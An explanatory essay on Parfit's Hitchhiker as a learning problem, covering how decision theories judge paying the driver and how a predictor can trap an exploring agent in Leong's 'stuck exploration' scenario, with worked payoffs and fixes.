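# Exploration by an agent whose choices are predicted: Parfit's Hitchhiker as a learning problem

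## The repeated hitchhiker: states, policies, predictors and exploration

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A driver finds a traveller stuck in a desert and offers a lift into town, for a fee that the traveller can pay only after arriving. The driver can read intentions and will help only someone who is going to pay. Once in town, the traveller already has what he wanted, so he gains nothing by paying.

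A single encounter raises the question of whether it is rational to pay. The problem changes when the same agent meets the driver repeatedly and has to learn from experience what works. To see what happens, such an agent must sometimes try actions that do not look best, but here the driver reacts to the agent's plan before the agent can carry it out.

### The story and its later version

In the opening chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there and offers a great reward for a ride home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he has to promise. But he is transparent, because a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows that he would break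 the promise, and the driver can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though the decision would get him home. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, and a man who knows that he is never self-denying knows that he will not pay once he is home. He would need the disposition of a trustworthy person, and he would need to still have it when payment is due. Parfit's target was the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He concluded that some people do worse by never acting against their own interest. He did not think that this refutes the theory, because the theory itself implies that such people should acquire the better disposition if they can.

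Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, gave a harsher version of the story in his short essay *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The traveller is about to die of thirst, and the price of the lift is $100 from a cash machine in town. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading the tiny facial movements that betray a lie. Both men are perfectly selfish. The traveller's transparency now depends on the driver's skill. The driver gives the lift if he predicts that the traveller will pay, and otherwise drives off.

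Yudkowsky's later version, *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), raises the price to $1,000 and has the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will probably think something else in the city. This closes off the trick of sincerely intending to pay while in the desert and dropping the intention on arrival. Yudkowsky also points out that this driver has ordinary motives, unlike the mysterious beings in many similar puzzles. He wants his money without the bother of suing for it.

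### The game played repeatedly

Chris Leong's *Stuck Exploration* turned the hitchhiker story into a learning problem. A reader pointed out that a traveller who dies can't learn, so Leong replaced death with a large loss of utility (a number for how good an outcome is for the agent). This brings the case closer to Parfit's original, where a traveller who wasn't trusted lost only a night. Leong's agent also starts out knowing less than Parfit's or Yudkowsky's traveller. It isn't told that the driver is a perfect predictor, and has to keep playing until it works that out.

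Each round begins in the desert. The driver examines the agent and predicts what it would do in town. If he predicts a refusal, he leaves, and the round is over. If he predicts payment, he takes the agent to town, where it pays or refuses. Then the next round starts, with the agent back in the desert but keeping whatever it has learned. Let the payoffs be these:

| Outcome of the round | Reward |
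|---|---|
| The driver leaves the agent in the desert | −1,000 |
| The agent gets a lift and pays | −100 |
| The agent gets a lift and does not pay | 0 |

A selfish traveller would like the free ride best, and a driver who never errs never gives one.

The driver doesn't have to be that good, however. Yudkowsky remarks that someone fairly good at reading faces is enough to create the problem, provided the traveller values the improved chance of survival at more than the fare. Suppose the driver reads the traveller correctly with probability *q*. With the payoffs above, a traveller who always pays averages −100*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) per round, and one who always refuses averages −1,000*q*. Always paying does better whenever *q* is above 10/19, or about 53 percent, which is only slightly better than chance. This is a comparison of lifelong policies, and decision theories disagree on the separate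 question of whether an agent already in town has reason to pay.

### States, policies and predictors

The vocabulary for the repeated game comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. A *state* is a situation in which the agent must act. The only state that matters here is being in town after the lift, since the driver makes the decision in the desert. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In town, the agent can pay or refuse.

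A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the agent's action or the probability of each action. "Always pay in town" and "pay in town with probability 0.95, otherwise refuse" are both policies. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that an agent with policy π takes action *a* in state *s*. The second policy therefore has π(pay | town) = 0.95. A policy also covers states the agent never reaches. A traveller who spends every night in the desert still has a policy for town, and he is in the desert because of that policy.

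A *commitment* is narrower. It is a settled plan to take a given action in a given state, and it stands until the agent carries it out or withdraws it. For example, if an agent resolves to refuse the next time it is in town, that commitment stands until the visit, however many rounds away, unless the agent withdraws it first.

A *predictor* is anyone or anything that responds to the agent's future choice before the agent makes it, such as the driver in the example. How much the predictor knows matters once the agent randomises. Suppose the traveller again pays with probability 0.95, and the driver foresees the actual choice in each round. The driver then leaves the traveller behind in exactly those rounds, one in twenty, when the traveller would have refused to pay. The traveller averages −145 and never gets a ride without paying.

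Now suppose that the driver knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the dice. Bell and colleagues model such a predictor by drawing the prediction from the policy's own probabilities. The driver then gives a lift in 95 percent of rounds, whatever the dice later show, and the average reward is about −140. The gap in reward is small, but the traveller now sometimes reaches town and refuses to pay. Bell and colleagues think their model is more realistic for artificial agents, because someone who has an agent's source code may be able to work out its probabilities without being able to foresee each pseudo-random draw.

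Most learning theory leaves out predictors. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the usual analyses assume a fixed environment, which responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the current state *s* and action *a* determine the probabilities of each next state and reward. Bell and colleagues add the policy π as an input, so that the next state *s*′ is a random function *T*(*s*, *a*, π) and the reward is a random function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π). They call the result a Newcomblike decision process. The hitchhiker problem fits this model well because the probability of getting from the desert to town depends on π(pay | town).

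Their own example is a self-driving car that is tested by having it choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving will probably look like the better choice. The manufacturer then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. People learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, which makes journeys slower and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily experiment measured the effect of a careful action but could not have measured the effect of a careful policy that everyone knows about.

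### Newcomb's problem

The word "Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and that *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophy. In its usual form, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet agents who take only the opaque box almost always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

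In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets to choose in every round because the predictor controls only the contents of a box. The agent can therefore take one box today and two tomorrow to compare the results. Parfit's traveller may not get to choose at all, since that depends on the driver. The variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is closer to the hitchhiker. The agent can see the million before choosing, much as the traveller can see the town before paying. Yudkowsky describes these two cases as structurally similar, if the traveller values his life at a million dollars.

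### Why a learner has to explore

An *action value*, or Q-value, is the estimated total reward from taking a given action in a given state. In town the round ends with the agent's choice, so the correct values are simple: −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. But the agent begins with guesses. A common way of improving them is to move the old estimate part of the way towards the reward that has just come in:

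new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a widely used method, has an extra term for what the agent can expect in later states, which is zero when the round is over. The agent applies the rule only to the action it has just taken, so when it pays, it updates its estimate for paying and leaves its estimate for refusing unchanged.

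This causes trouble even without a predictor. Suppose the driver takes everyone to town and asks for 100 on arrival, and the traveller wrongly believes that refusing would bring in the police and cost him 500. His estimates are then −100 for paying and −500 for refusing. If he always takes the action with the better estimate, he pays on every trip for the rest of his life. He never learns that he is wrong about the police, because he could only find out by refusing.

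The opposite mistake, overrating an action, is easier to correct because the agent tries the action and sees the result. If refusing really carried a penalty of 500 and the traveller thought it carried none, he would refuse, lose 500 and revise his estimate. An agent that underrates an action may never try it, so the mistake can last forever.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means taking an action that does not look best now in order to learn what it brings. The simplest method is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. The agent takes the action with the best estimate, except with a small probability epsilon, when it tries another. With epsilon at 0.05, the traveller refuses to pay on about one trip in twenty. No police appear, and the reward is 0. With α at 0.5, three refusals raise his estimate for refusing from −500 to −250, then to −125, and then to −62.5, which is better than the −100 for paying.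 This takes around sixty trips, and from then on he mostly rides free.

Three trials suffice here because the reward for refusing is always the same. Where rewards vary by chance, an agent needs many more, and theorists who want a guarantee require infinitely many. Bell and colleagues say that an agent "explores infinitely often" if it takes every action in every state infinitely many times. Epsilon may shrink towards zero as the agent learns, but it must shrink slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

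To meet that condition, the agent has to keep reaching the state where the unpromising action is available, and keep trying the action there. The indifferent driver brings the traveller to town every time, whatever the traveller intends to do there, so a little randomness in the traveller's choices is enough. Parfit's driver first considers what the traveller intends to do, so the predictor controls whether the traveller reaches the state where the action can be tried.

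## How decision theories judge paying once in town

Suppose the traveller plays only one round and has nothing left to learn about it. He knows the fare, how bad a night in the desert would be and how often the driver reads people correctly. The driver has brought him to town. The traveller is selfish, nobody will ever hear whether he paid, and he will never need another lift. Does he have any reason to pay the 100?

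Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the main answers in a common form. The agent gives each action *a* an expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome *o*, if the agent does *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*. Defenders of the rival theories agree that the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to interpret the "if". To imagine taking an action, the traveller has to change part of his picture of the world and keep the rest fixed, and whether he pays depends on what he keeps fixed.

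### Deciding from inside the town

Under *causal decision theory*, the agent compares actions by varying only the action and its effects. The lift is in the past, so paying can't cause it. Paying is therefore worth −100 and refusing 0, and the traveller refuses. The driver's accuracy plays no part in this calculation, but a driver who is right 99 percent of the time can follow the same reasoning, and leaves 99 out of 100 such travellers in the desert.

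A causal agent who foresees this while still in the desert will want to sign a binding contract to pay if someone offers him one, because signing would cause the driver to predict payment. With the 99 percent driver, the contract would raise his expected reward from −990 to −109, so he would sacrifice up to 881 in reward to get it. But he has to sign before the driver makes the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI system's original source code and uses it to work out whether the system will later bind itself to refuse. A causal agent sees no point in binding itself after the copy exists, since nothing it does can affect the copy, so it stays open to blackmail that it could have prevented.

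Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each action by how well things would probably go, given the news that she takes it. In Newcomb's problem this favours taking one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent can expect $990,000 given that she takes only the opaque box, and $11,000 given that she takes both.

It might seem that an evidential agent should pay the driver for the same reason, since people who pay usually get lifts. In town, however, he already knows that he got one. He conditions on everything he has observed, and so he compares

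E(reward | in town, pays) = −100

E(reward | in town, refuses) = 0

A hitchhiker who follows evidential decision theory also refuses to pay once he is in town. Refusing would be evidence that he is the sort of person drivers leave behind, but he already knows that this driver didn't leave him behind. A good driver will have predicted that he would refuse.

Knowing that he is in town hurts the evidential agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, he would pay for a blindfold.

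### Evaluating the policy before the ride

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study how these theories apply when an agent acts and observes several times in a row. They find that evidential theory then has two versions. An *action-evidential* agent conditions only on the action he is about to take, while a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on his whole future policy, including what he would do in situations that may never come up.

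Their closest case to the hitchhiker is a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. One policy is to look and then take only that box, whatever it contains. If the predictor errs one time in a hundred, this policy has an action-evidential value of 500,000, because looking gives no evidence about the prediction and the box is as likely to be full as empty. Its policy-evidential value is 990,000, because having a policy of taking one box is good evidence that the box is full.

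Even so, the policy-evidential agent doesn't adopt it. Everitt and colleagues require policies to be *time-consistent*, meaning that each action must still look best when the time comes to take it. Once the agent sees that the box is full, taking both boxes brings 1,001,000 and taking one brings 1,000,000. He knows that he would then take both, so he chooses not to look and takes one box.

The traveller can't choose not to look, since he will notice that he is in town. Suppose that before the ride he conditions on being someone who pays there, and then on being someone who refuses. If the driver is right with probability *q*, paying is worth 900*q* − 1,000 and refusing is worth −1,000*q*, the same as the averages for the lifelong policies in the repeated game. Paying is again better when *q* is above 10/19. More generally, for a fare *f* and a loss *L* in the desert, paying is better when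 *q* is above *L*/(2*L* − *f*). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is $1,000 and the traveller values his life at $1,000,000, so paying is better even if the driver is right only 50.03 percent of the time. If the fare in the running example rose to 500, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for paying to be better.

So the evidential agent favours paying when he evaluates whole policies in the desert, but refusing when he evaluates actions in town. If he must be time-consistent, he refuses. Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent couldn't make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable whenever it rains, because once it rained he would usually prefer to do something else. A plan to pay fails for the same reason, since the agent would prefer to refuse once he was in town.

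Their formal definition also fits the hitchhiker less neatly than the calculation above. They represent a policy by all the histories in which the agent never departs from it. A night in the desert departs from neither paying nor refusing, since it gives no direct evidence of what the traveller would do in town. Including these nights under both policies narrows the gap between their values, although paying still has the higher value with a reliable driver.

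Considering whole policies doesn't help the causal agent in the model. The prediction is already part of the hidden state of the world when he starts to act, and he doesn't treat his later actions as evidence about it.

### Functional decision theory and updateless choice

In *functional decision theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, an agent's decision is the output of a fixed procedure that other people can also run or model. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still showed 7,336. The agent therefore imagines his procedure giving a different output and everything that depends on that output changing with it, while the rest stays fixed.

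In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the traveller has to answer the driver's question, so he first works out what he will do in town. The driver reads this forecast in his face, and if the traveller knows himself well, it will match his later decision. In town, he considers what his procedure could return given the input "in town". If it returned "pay", the 99 percent driver would probably have predicted payment, and the expected reward would be −109. If it returned "refuse", the expected reward would be −990, so he pays.

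Yudkowsky and Soares accept the strange consequence that an agent already in town gives weight to a scenario in which he is still in the desert. In their view, the agent uses an observation to identify which output he is now choosing, but not to rule out scenarios in which he would never have made that observation.

The theory has a technical gap, which its proponents acknowledge. If the procedure returns "pay", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "refuse" on the same input. The agent must still consider what would happen if it did, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of what else would then be different. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside others like themselves, avoids such suppositions by using the action-evidential theory, under which an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents.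 But in the fully described hitchhiker case, an action-evidential agent who is certain of being in town refuses to pay.

*Updateless choice* also leads to payment, by a shorter argument. The agent chooses the policy that is best from a standpoint before the observation arrives, and then follows it. From the desert, paying is the better policy with a good driver, so the traveller chooses it and pays when he gets to town. Soares and Fallenstein show that even a causal agent can choose in this way. If the traveller settles on a policy before the driver reads him, the policy causes the prediction, and he doesn't have to imagine a procedure with an impossible output. That problem returns if the driver read him before the standpoint from which he chooses.

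The verdicts for a 99 percent driver are these:

| Theory | What the traveller holds fixed | Paying compared with refusing | Choice in town | Expected reward from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Everything his action doesn't cause, including the lift | −100 against 0 | Refuses | −990 |
| Evidential | Everything he has observed, including the lift | −100 against 0 | Refuses | −990 |
| Functional | Everything that doesn't depend on the output of his procedure | −109 against −990 | Pays | −109 |
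| Updateless | What he believed before the ride | −109 against −990 | Pays | −109 |

### The case for refusing

Many philosophers think the last column, which looks like a strong argument for paying, is an answer to the wrong question. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his examples, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, since people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same objection applies to the hitchhiker. Once in town, he can no longer choose between town and desert, only whether to keep 100.

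Schwarz also disputes that functional agents do better. Suppose 1,000 travellers would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and the driver predicts correctly 99 percent of the time. About 990 payers reach town and lose 100 each, while about 10 refusers reach town and lose nothing. The rest stay in the desert. The refusers in town do better than the payers there by 100 each, but across everyone who started out, the payers do better by 881 on average. Schwarz agrees that selfish functional agents often do better when everyone is counted, and that an engineer who wanted to maximize an agent's lifetime utility might care about this. But he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational in town.

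The agent's engineer could also change what the agent wants. A causal agent who would mind breaking his word more than losing 100 pays in town, and a driver who can see this gives him a lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered the complaint that such problems reward irrationality. They argue that the predictor responds only to what people will do, so anyone can get the reward by predictably doing what it rewards. It would be unfair, in their view, if it punished people for how they reach a decision. They add that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had.

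A reader of Schwarz's essay, artifax, argued that the situations in which a causal agent does better can't occur if the predictor never errs, and are rare if it rarely errs. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes err, and that he would rather compare theories across many decision problems without asking how the agent got into them, though he admitted he couldn't prove this was the right test. Another reader, dxu, suggested that someone who faces the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that his choice determines whether he is real or hypothetical, but Schwarz replied that he was sure he himself was real.

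Neal (2026) takes a similar thought more seriously in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of causal theory. Neal argues that an agent should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, as any predictor that people could build today would have to. But a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a good enough simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the million to be in the box. Neal concludes that causal theory then recommends taking one box.

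The same reasoning would lead a causal traveller to pay a driver who simulates him. If he is the simulation, paying gets the real traveller a lift and saves him at least 900. If he is the real traveller, paying costs him 100. Provided the simulation cares about the real traveller's reward, paying is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above one in ten. The causal traveller still refuses to pay a driver who only watches for blushes.

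Whether payers do better overall also depends on what the driver bases the prediction on. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories in Newcomb's problem by the average utility that agents would get if they followed each one. The result depends on how strongly the agent's theory affects the prediction, from determining it completely to having no effect. A driver who judged travellers by their clothes would give lifts to the same people whatever their theory, so those who refused to pay would save the fare.

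The natural measure for the repeated game is the average reward over all rounds, because the agent's total reward includes every night in the desert. On that measure, paying is the better policy with any driver above the threshold. This is compatible with Schwarz's view about the man in town.

### Commitment and the toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raised much the same difficulty without a prediction of the act. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects the intention and the money arrives in the morning, so the winner can keep it without drinking. But a person who knows he will have no reason to drink in the afternoon can hardly intend at midnight to do so. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just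 because having it would benefit them, and that they need a reason for the action itself. Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same obstacle when he tries to sincerely promise to pay.

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier thought that the agent could have a reason to pay once in town. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen contrasts a *sophisticated* chooser, who foresees his later preferences and adopts only plans that he will then want to carry out, with a *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and carries it out because he has adopted it. A sophisticated traveller foresees that he won't want to pay once in town, so he needs a binding contract to get the ride. A resolute traveller needs only the money for the fare, because he will pay as planned. McClennen took this advantage as evidence that resolute choice can be rational for someone who cares only about results.

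Gauthier's essay *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a test for when to go through with a plan. When the time comes to act, the agent asks whether he will do better by continuing than he would have done if he had never adopted the plan. The traveller in town pays, because −100 is better than the −1,000 of a night in the desert. If he finds on arrival that the fare has risen to 1,200, he no longer has to pay under this test.

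Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier's essay as a forerunner of updateless choice, but Gauthier's test and updateless choice can lead to different choices. Suppose someone makes a threat that will almost certainly work, but it fails. Carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he should drop it. An updateless agent would carry it out if the policy of doing so had the highest expected value beforehand.

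Schwarz's objection also applies to Gauthier's test. In town, the traveller can't choose never to have made the plan, so someone who thinks only the remaining options matter will not accept the comparison.

### Refusing in a town that the refuser never reaches

Comparing paying with refusing in town is also problematic if the driver predicts perfectly (*q* = 1), because someone who never pays then never gets to town. The comparison requires supposing that he is there and refuses, which contradicts the description of the case. *Perfect Predictor*, a reference article on such cases, notes that it becomes unclear what the driver is predicting. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one could "prove" that the refuser ends up rich or dead.

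The evidential formula also fails, because calculating the expected reward given that he is in town and refuses means dividing by the probability of that event, which is zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

Chris Leong considers two other solutions in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) and rejects both. The first is to let the driver err occasionally. For example, he could draw a number from 1 to 10,000, give everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predict perfectly. Someone who refuses to pay would then get to town one time in 10,000, so it makes sense to ask what they would do there. But an agent might reasonably behave differently towards a perfect driver and an almost perfect one, and this method treats the two cases the same. The second solution is to have the driver predict whether the agent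 could consistently be in town. Leong objects that it is hard to see what a commitment about an impossible situation would mean.

His own answer is to ask about inputs instead of situations. The agent runs a procedure that receives a series of observations and returns an action. One part turns the observations into a label for a possible state of the world, and another chooses an action for each label. The procedure "never pay" returns "don't pay" for the label that means town, whether or not the agent ever receives the observations that lead to that label. The driver predicts this output and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent then correctly observes that it is in the desert, so the contradiction disappears. In the running example, refusing is worth −1,000 and paying is worth −100.

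This works well for a computer program, since a programmer can feed it any input and see what it does. It is harder to apply to an agent that reasons about itself. If a committed refuser is convinced that the driver never errs and then sees the town around him, he might conclude that the driver is fallible after all, or that he himself is inside the driver's simulation, and the second conclusion could persuade him to pay. The driver would then have to predict what the agent concludes from evidence that the agent considers impossible. Leong's procedure avoids this by choosing the action directly from the label, so the agent cannot reason from the contradiction. Leong also notes that when several series of observations lead to the same state, the problem has to specify which one the driver has in mind, because the agent might respond to them differently.

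In a later note, Leong wrote that updateless decision theory already does something very similar. He saw his contribution as making explicit that the theory's policies include responses to observations the agent could never consistently make. Infra-Bayesian theory, an approach to learning under deep uncertainty, excludes such cases through a condition called pseudocausality, which requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero.

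On Leong's account, the refuser stays in the desert because of a response he has never given, so he has no experience of what refusing to pay would lead to.

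## How a planned trial can keep the agent out of the state it needs

An agent that has always paid in town doesn't know what refusing leads to either, and it may want to find out. Suppose it believes, like the traveller in the earlier example, that refusing would bring in the police and cost 500. If the driver took everyone to town, the agent could test this belief just by refusing once. Leong's *Stuck Exploration*, from February 2020, describes what happens when the driver can foresee the test.

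### The visit that never comes

The agent has just paid and is back in the desert. It decides to refuse to pay the next time it is in town. The driver arrives, examines the agent, foresees the refusal and drives off, so the agent loses 1,000. When the next round begins, the agent still hasn't been in town since it made the plan, so the plan still applies. The driver foresees the same refusal and drives off again, and every later round goes the same way. Leong calls this *stuck exploration* because the exploration never resolves.

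The agent learns nothing about the town while this goes on. It neither pays nor refuses, so its estimates stay at −100 for paying and −500 for refusing. It may notice that it is losing 1,000 a round, but it has no choice to make in the desert, so it doesn't count the losses against anything it does in town. It still estimates that paying is better, and it plans to go back to paying after refusing once.

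Three conditions together trap the agent: the plan ends only when the agent carries it out, the agent can carry it out only in town, and the driver's decision depends on the plan. If any one of them fails, the agent escapes. If it dropped the plan after a bad week, the driver would take it to town the next day. If it could owe the same fare to a bus company that carried everyone, it could complete the experiment by refusing to pay the company. And if the driver ignored its intentions, the agent would soon reach town and could carry out its plan there. Rare visits to town alone don't cause the problem, since a driver who decided by coin toss would still pick up the agent within two rounds on average.

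An agent can have such a plan without anything like a human resolution. The rule "refuse on every tenth visit" is enough. The agent pays nine times but never makes a tenth visit, so its count of visits stays at nine.

An ordinary epsilon-greedy program can get stuck in the same way by accident. Computers usually take their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula that produces each number from the one before. Suppose the program draws a number only when it is in town, and refuses to pay if the number is below 0.05. Eventually the next number in the sequence will be below 0.05, and a driver who can run the formula will know this and drive off. Since the program draws no numbers in the desert, the same number is still next the following day, and the driver leaves it there again.

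### A plan to pay goes through

Suppose an agent normally refuses to pay and so spends every night in the desert. It plans to pay the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and gives it a lift, the agent pays 100, and the plan is complete after one round. The agent then goes back to refusing and spends its nights in the desert again.

The driver takes the agent to town only if the agent plans to pay. When it plans to refuse, it never gets to town, so it can't try refusing there. Its record of what happened in town will therefore contain only payments, whatever it plans.

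As a result, an agent that normally refuses to pay can do better in the long run than one that normally pays, even though refusing is the worse habit. Suppose the refusing agent has a 10 percent chance, at the start of each round, of planning to pay on its next visit. It averages 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −910 per round. An agent that normally pays, but now and then plans to refuse on its next visit, eventually loses 1,000 in every round.

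### What the trap costs

Suppose an agent that normally pays has a 10 percent chance, after each visit, of planning a refusal for the next one. It pays 10 times on average and then loses 1,000 in every round after that. Over 1,000 rounds, it averages about −991 per round, compared with −100 for an agent that always pays.

Exploring less often only delays this. With a chance of 1 percent after each visit, the agent pays 100 times on average before it gets stuck. A chance that shrinks over time doesn't help either, if it shrinks slowly enough to satisfy the theorists who want exploration never to stop. Say the chance is 1/2 after the first visit, 1/3 after the second, and 1/(*n* + 1) after visit number *n*. The probability that the agent has made no plan to refuse after *N* visits is

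1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1)

which falls towards zero, so the agent is certain to get stuck at some point. If the chance shrinks faster, as 1/(*n* + 1)², the agent has an even chance of never getting stuck. But it escapes only in the cases where it never plans to refuse at all. With an indifferent driver, the slower schedule would guarantee endless exploration. With a driver who never errs, it guarantees that exploration ends at the first attempt.

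### When the driver sometimes errs

In Leong's case, the driver predicts perfectly. Suppose instead that the driver recognises everyone who will pay but wrongly trusts a non-payer 1 percent of the time. An agent committed to refusing then has a 1 percent chance of a lift each round. On average, it spends 99 nights in the desert, losing 99,000, before the driver mistakenly gives it a lift and it refuses to pay, as planned.

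No police appear and the reward is 0. The agent correctly learns that, once it is in town, refusing to pay gives a higher reward than paying. If its learning rate is 0.5, as in the earlier example, it needs three refusals before its estimate for refusing is higher than its estimate for paying, which takes about 300 nights in the desert. An agent that simply acts on its estimates will then refuse by habit, and this driver will leave it in the desert 99 times out of 100, so it ends up worse off than if the experiment had failed and it had kept paying.

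With an error rate of *e*, the agent waits an average of (1 − *e*)/*e* nights. That is 9 nights if the driver trusts one non-payer in ten, 99 if he trusts one in a hundred and 999 if he trusts one in a thousand. The wait grows without limit as *e* approaches zero, so the agent is stuck forever only if the driver predicts perfectly. Even if perfect prediction is impossible, a very good driver can make the agent wait more nights than it will ever play.

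### Trials tied to the round

Leong's fix is to never plan a trial for "the next time" and instead let a pseudo-random rule based on the time decide when the agent explores. For example, the agent could put the current round's number through a scrambling formula and refuse to pay in that round if the result ends in 0. In one round out of ten, it would then plan to refuse once it reaches town.

Because the rule is only pseudo-random, a driver who knows the formula and the round number can still work out the agent's choice.

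Suppose the formula gives "refuse" in round 37. The driver leaves the agent in the desert, and the agent loses 1,000. But the round number goes up whether or not the agent has been in town. In round 38 the formula gives "pay", and the agent gets its lift. The agent never carries out the refusal planned for round 37. The epsilon-greedy program would also be able to get lifts again if it drew one number per round instead of one per visit.

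With a refusal planned in 10 percent of rounds and a perfect driver, the average reward is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190

This is far better than −1,000 but worse than the −100 for always paying. In general, the average is −100 − 900ε, where ε is the share of rounds in which the agent plans to refuse. An agent that explores in 1 percent of rounds averages −109.

The repair gets the agent back to town, but the agent still never gets to try refusing. The driver leaves it behind in exactly those rounds when it would have refused, so every time it reaches town, it pays. After 1,000 rounds, it has paid about 900 times and never refused. If it believed at the start that refusing would bring in the police, it still believes so. Leong points out that the agent will notice that it never takes the exploratory option in town, although whether it can work out why depends on how it reasons about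 itself.

### Plans that expire

The agent could also keep its plan for the next visit but set a time limit. Suppose that after each visit it has a 10 percent chance of planning a refusal, and that it drops the plan if it hasn't reached town within a given number of rounds. It then pays as usual on its next visit. A perfect driver leaves the agent in the desert until each plan expires. The average reward is about −182 if plans last one round, −550 if they last ten and −850 if they last fifty.

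With a perfect driver, the longer plans have no advantage, since none of them ever leads to a refusal in town. With the driver who trusts 1 percent of non-payers, a plan that lasts longer is more likely to succeed. A plan for one round has a 1 percent chance, a plan for ten rounds has a chance of just under 10 percent, and it takes 69 rounds to reach an even chance. The following table compares the rules, assuming that the agent goes on paying by habit whatever it learns:

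| When the agent plans to refuse | Average reward if the driver never errs | Average reward if he trusts 1% of non-payers | Refusals in town per 1,000 rounds, if he trusts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| In 10% of rounds, for that round only | −190 | −189 | 1 |
| After 10% of visits, for up to ten rounds | −550 | −537 | About 5 |
| After 10% of visits, until it has refused | −1,000 in the long run | −917 | About 9 |

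The open-ended plan gives the agent the most trials, but each one comes with a large loss. Under all three exploring rules, the agent spends an average of 99 nights in the desert for each time it refuses to pay in town. It loses 900 more on each of those nights than it would with a lift and a payment, and the refusal saves 100, so the average net loss per trial is 89,000. A time limit changes how often the agent gets a trial, but it can't reduce this loss. It does cap the loss from a single plan, which matters a great deal to an agent that doesn't know how good the driver is at predicting.

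A time limit also fails if the clock stops while the agent is in the desert. A plan to refuse that expires after three more visits to town never expires, because the plan keeps the agent out of town. The limit also fails if the agent renews the plan for the same reason it made it. An agent that explores by picking the action it has tried least will do this, because it has still never refused when the plan expires.

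Finally, the agent does not get to try refusing if it drops its plan to refuse as soon as it sees the town. A good driver foresees that the agent will pay and gives it a lift, and it pays. The driver responds to what the agent would do in town in that round, whatever the agent has planned in the desert.

### The dispute under Leong's post

Readers of Leong's post disagreed about whether he had found a problem. One compared the case to betting on a coin. The bettor hears that heads will win him $1,000 and tails $1, but he doesn't know that the coin always lands tails. After a few losses, he notices the bias and changes his bet. This reader thought that an agent that kept doing badly with a commitment to refuse would likewise try something else, such as a commitment to pay. Leong replied that the coin would have to depend on a prediction of the bet, and the reader asked why that should make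 a difference. A blunter objection in the thread was that the trap comes entirely from the agent's failure to explore or update, so it is an ordinary problem caused by a broken agent.

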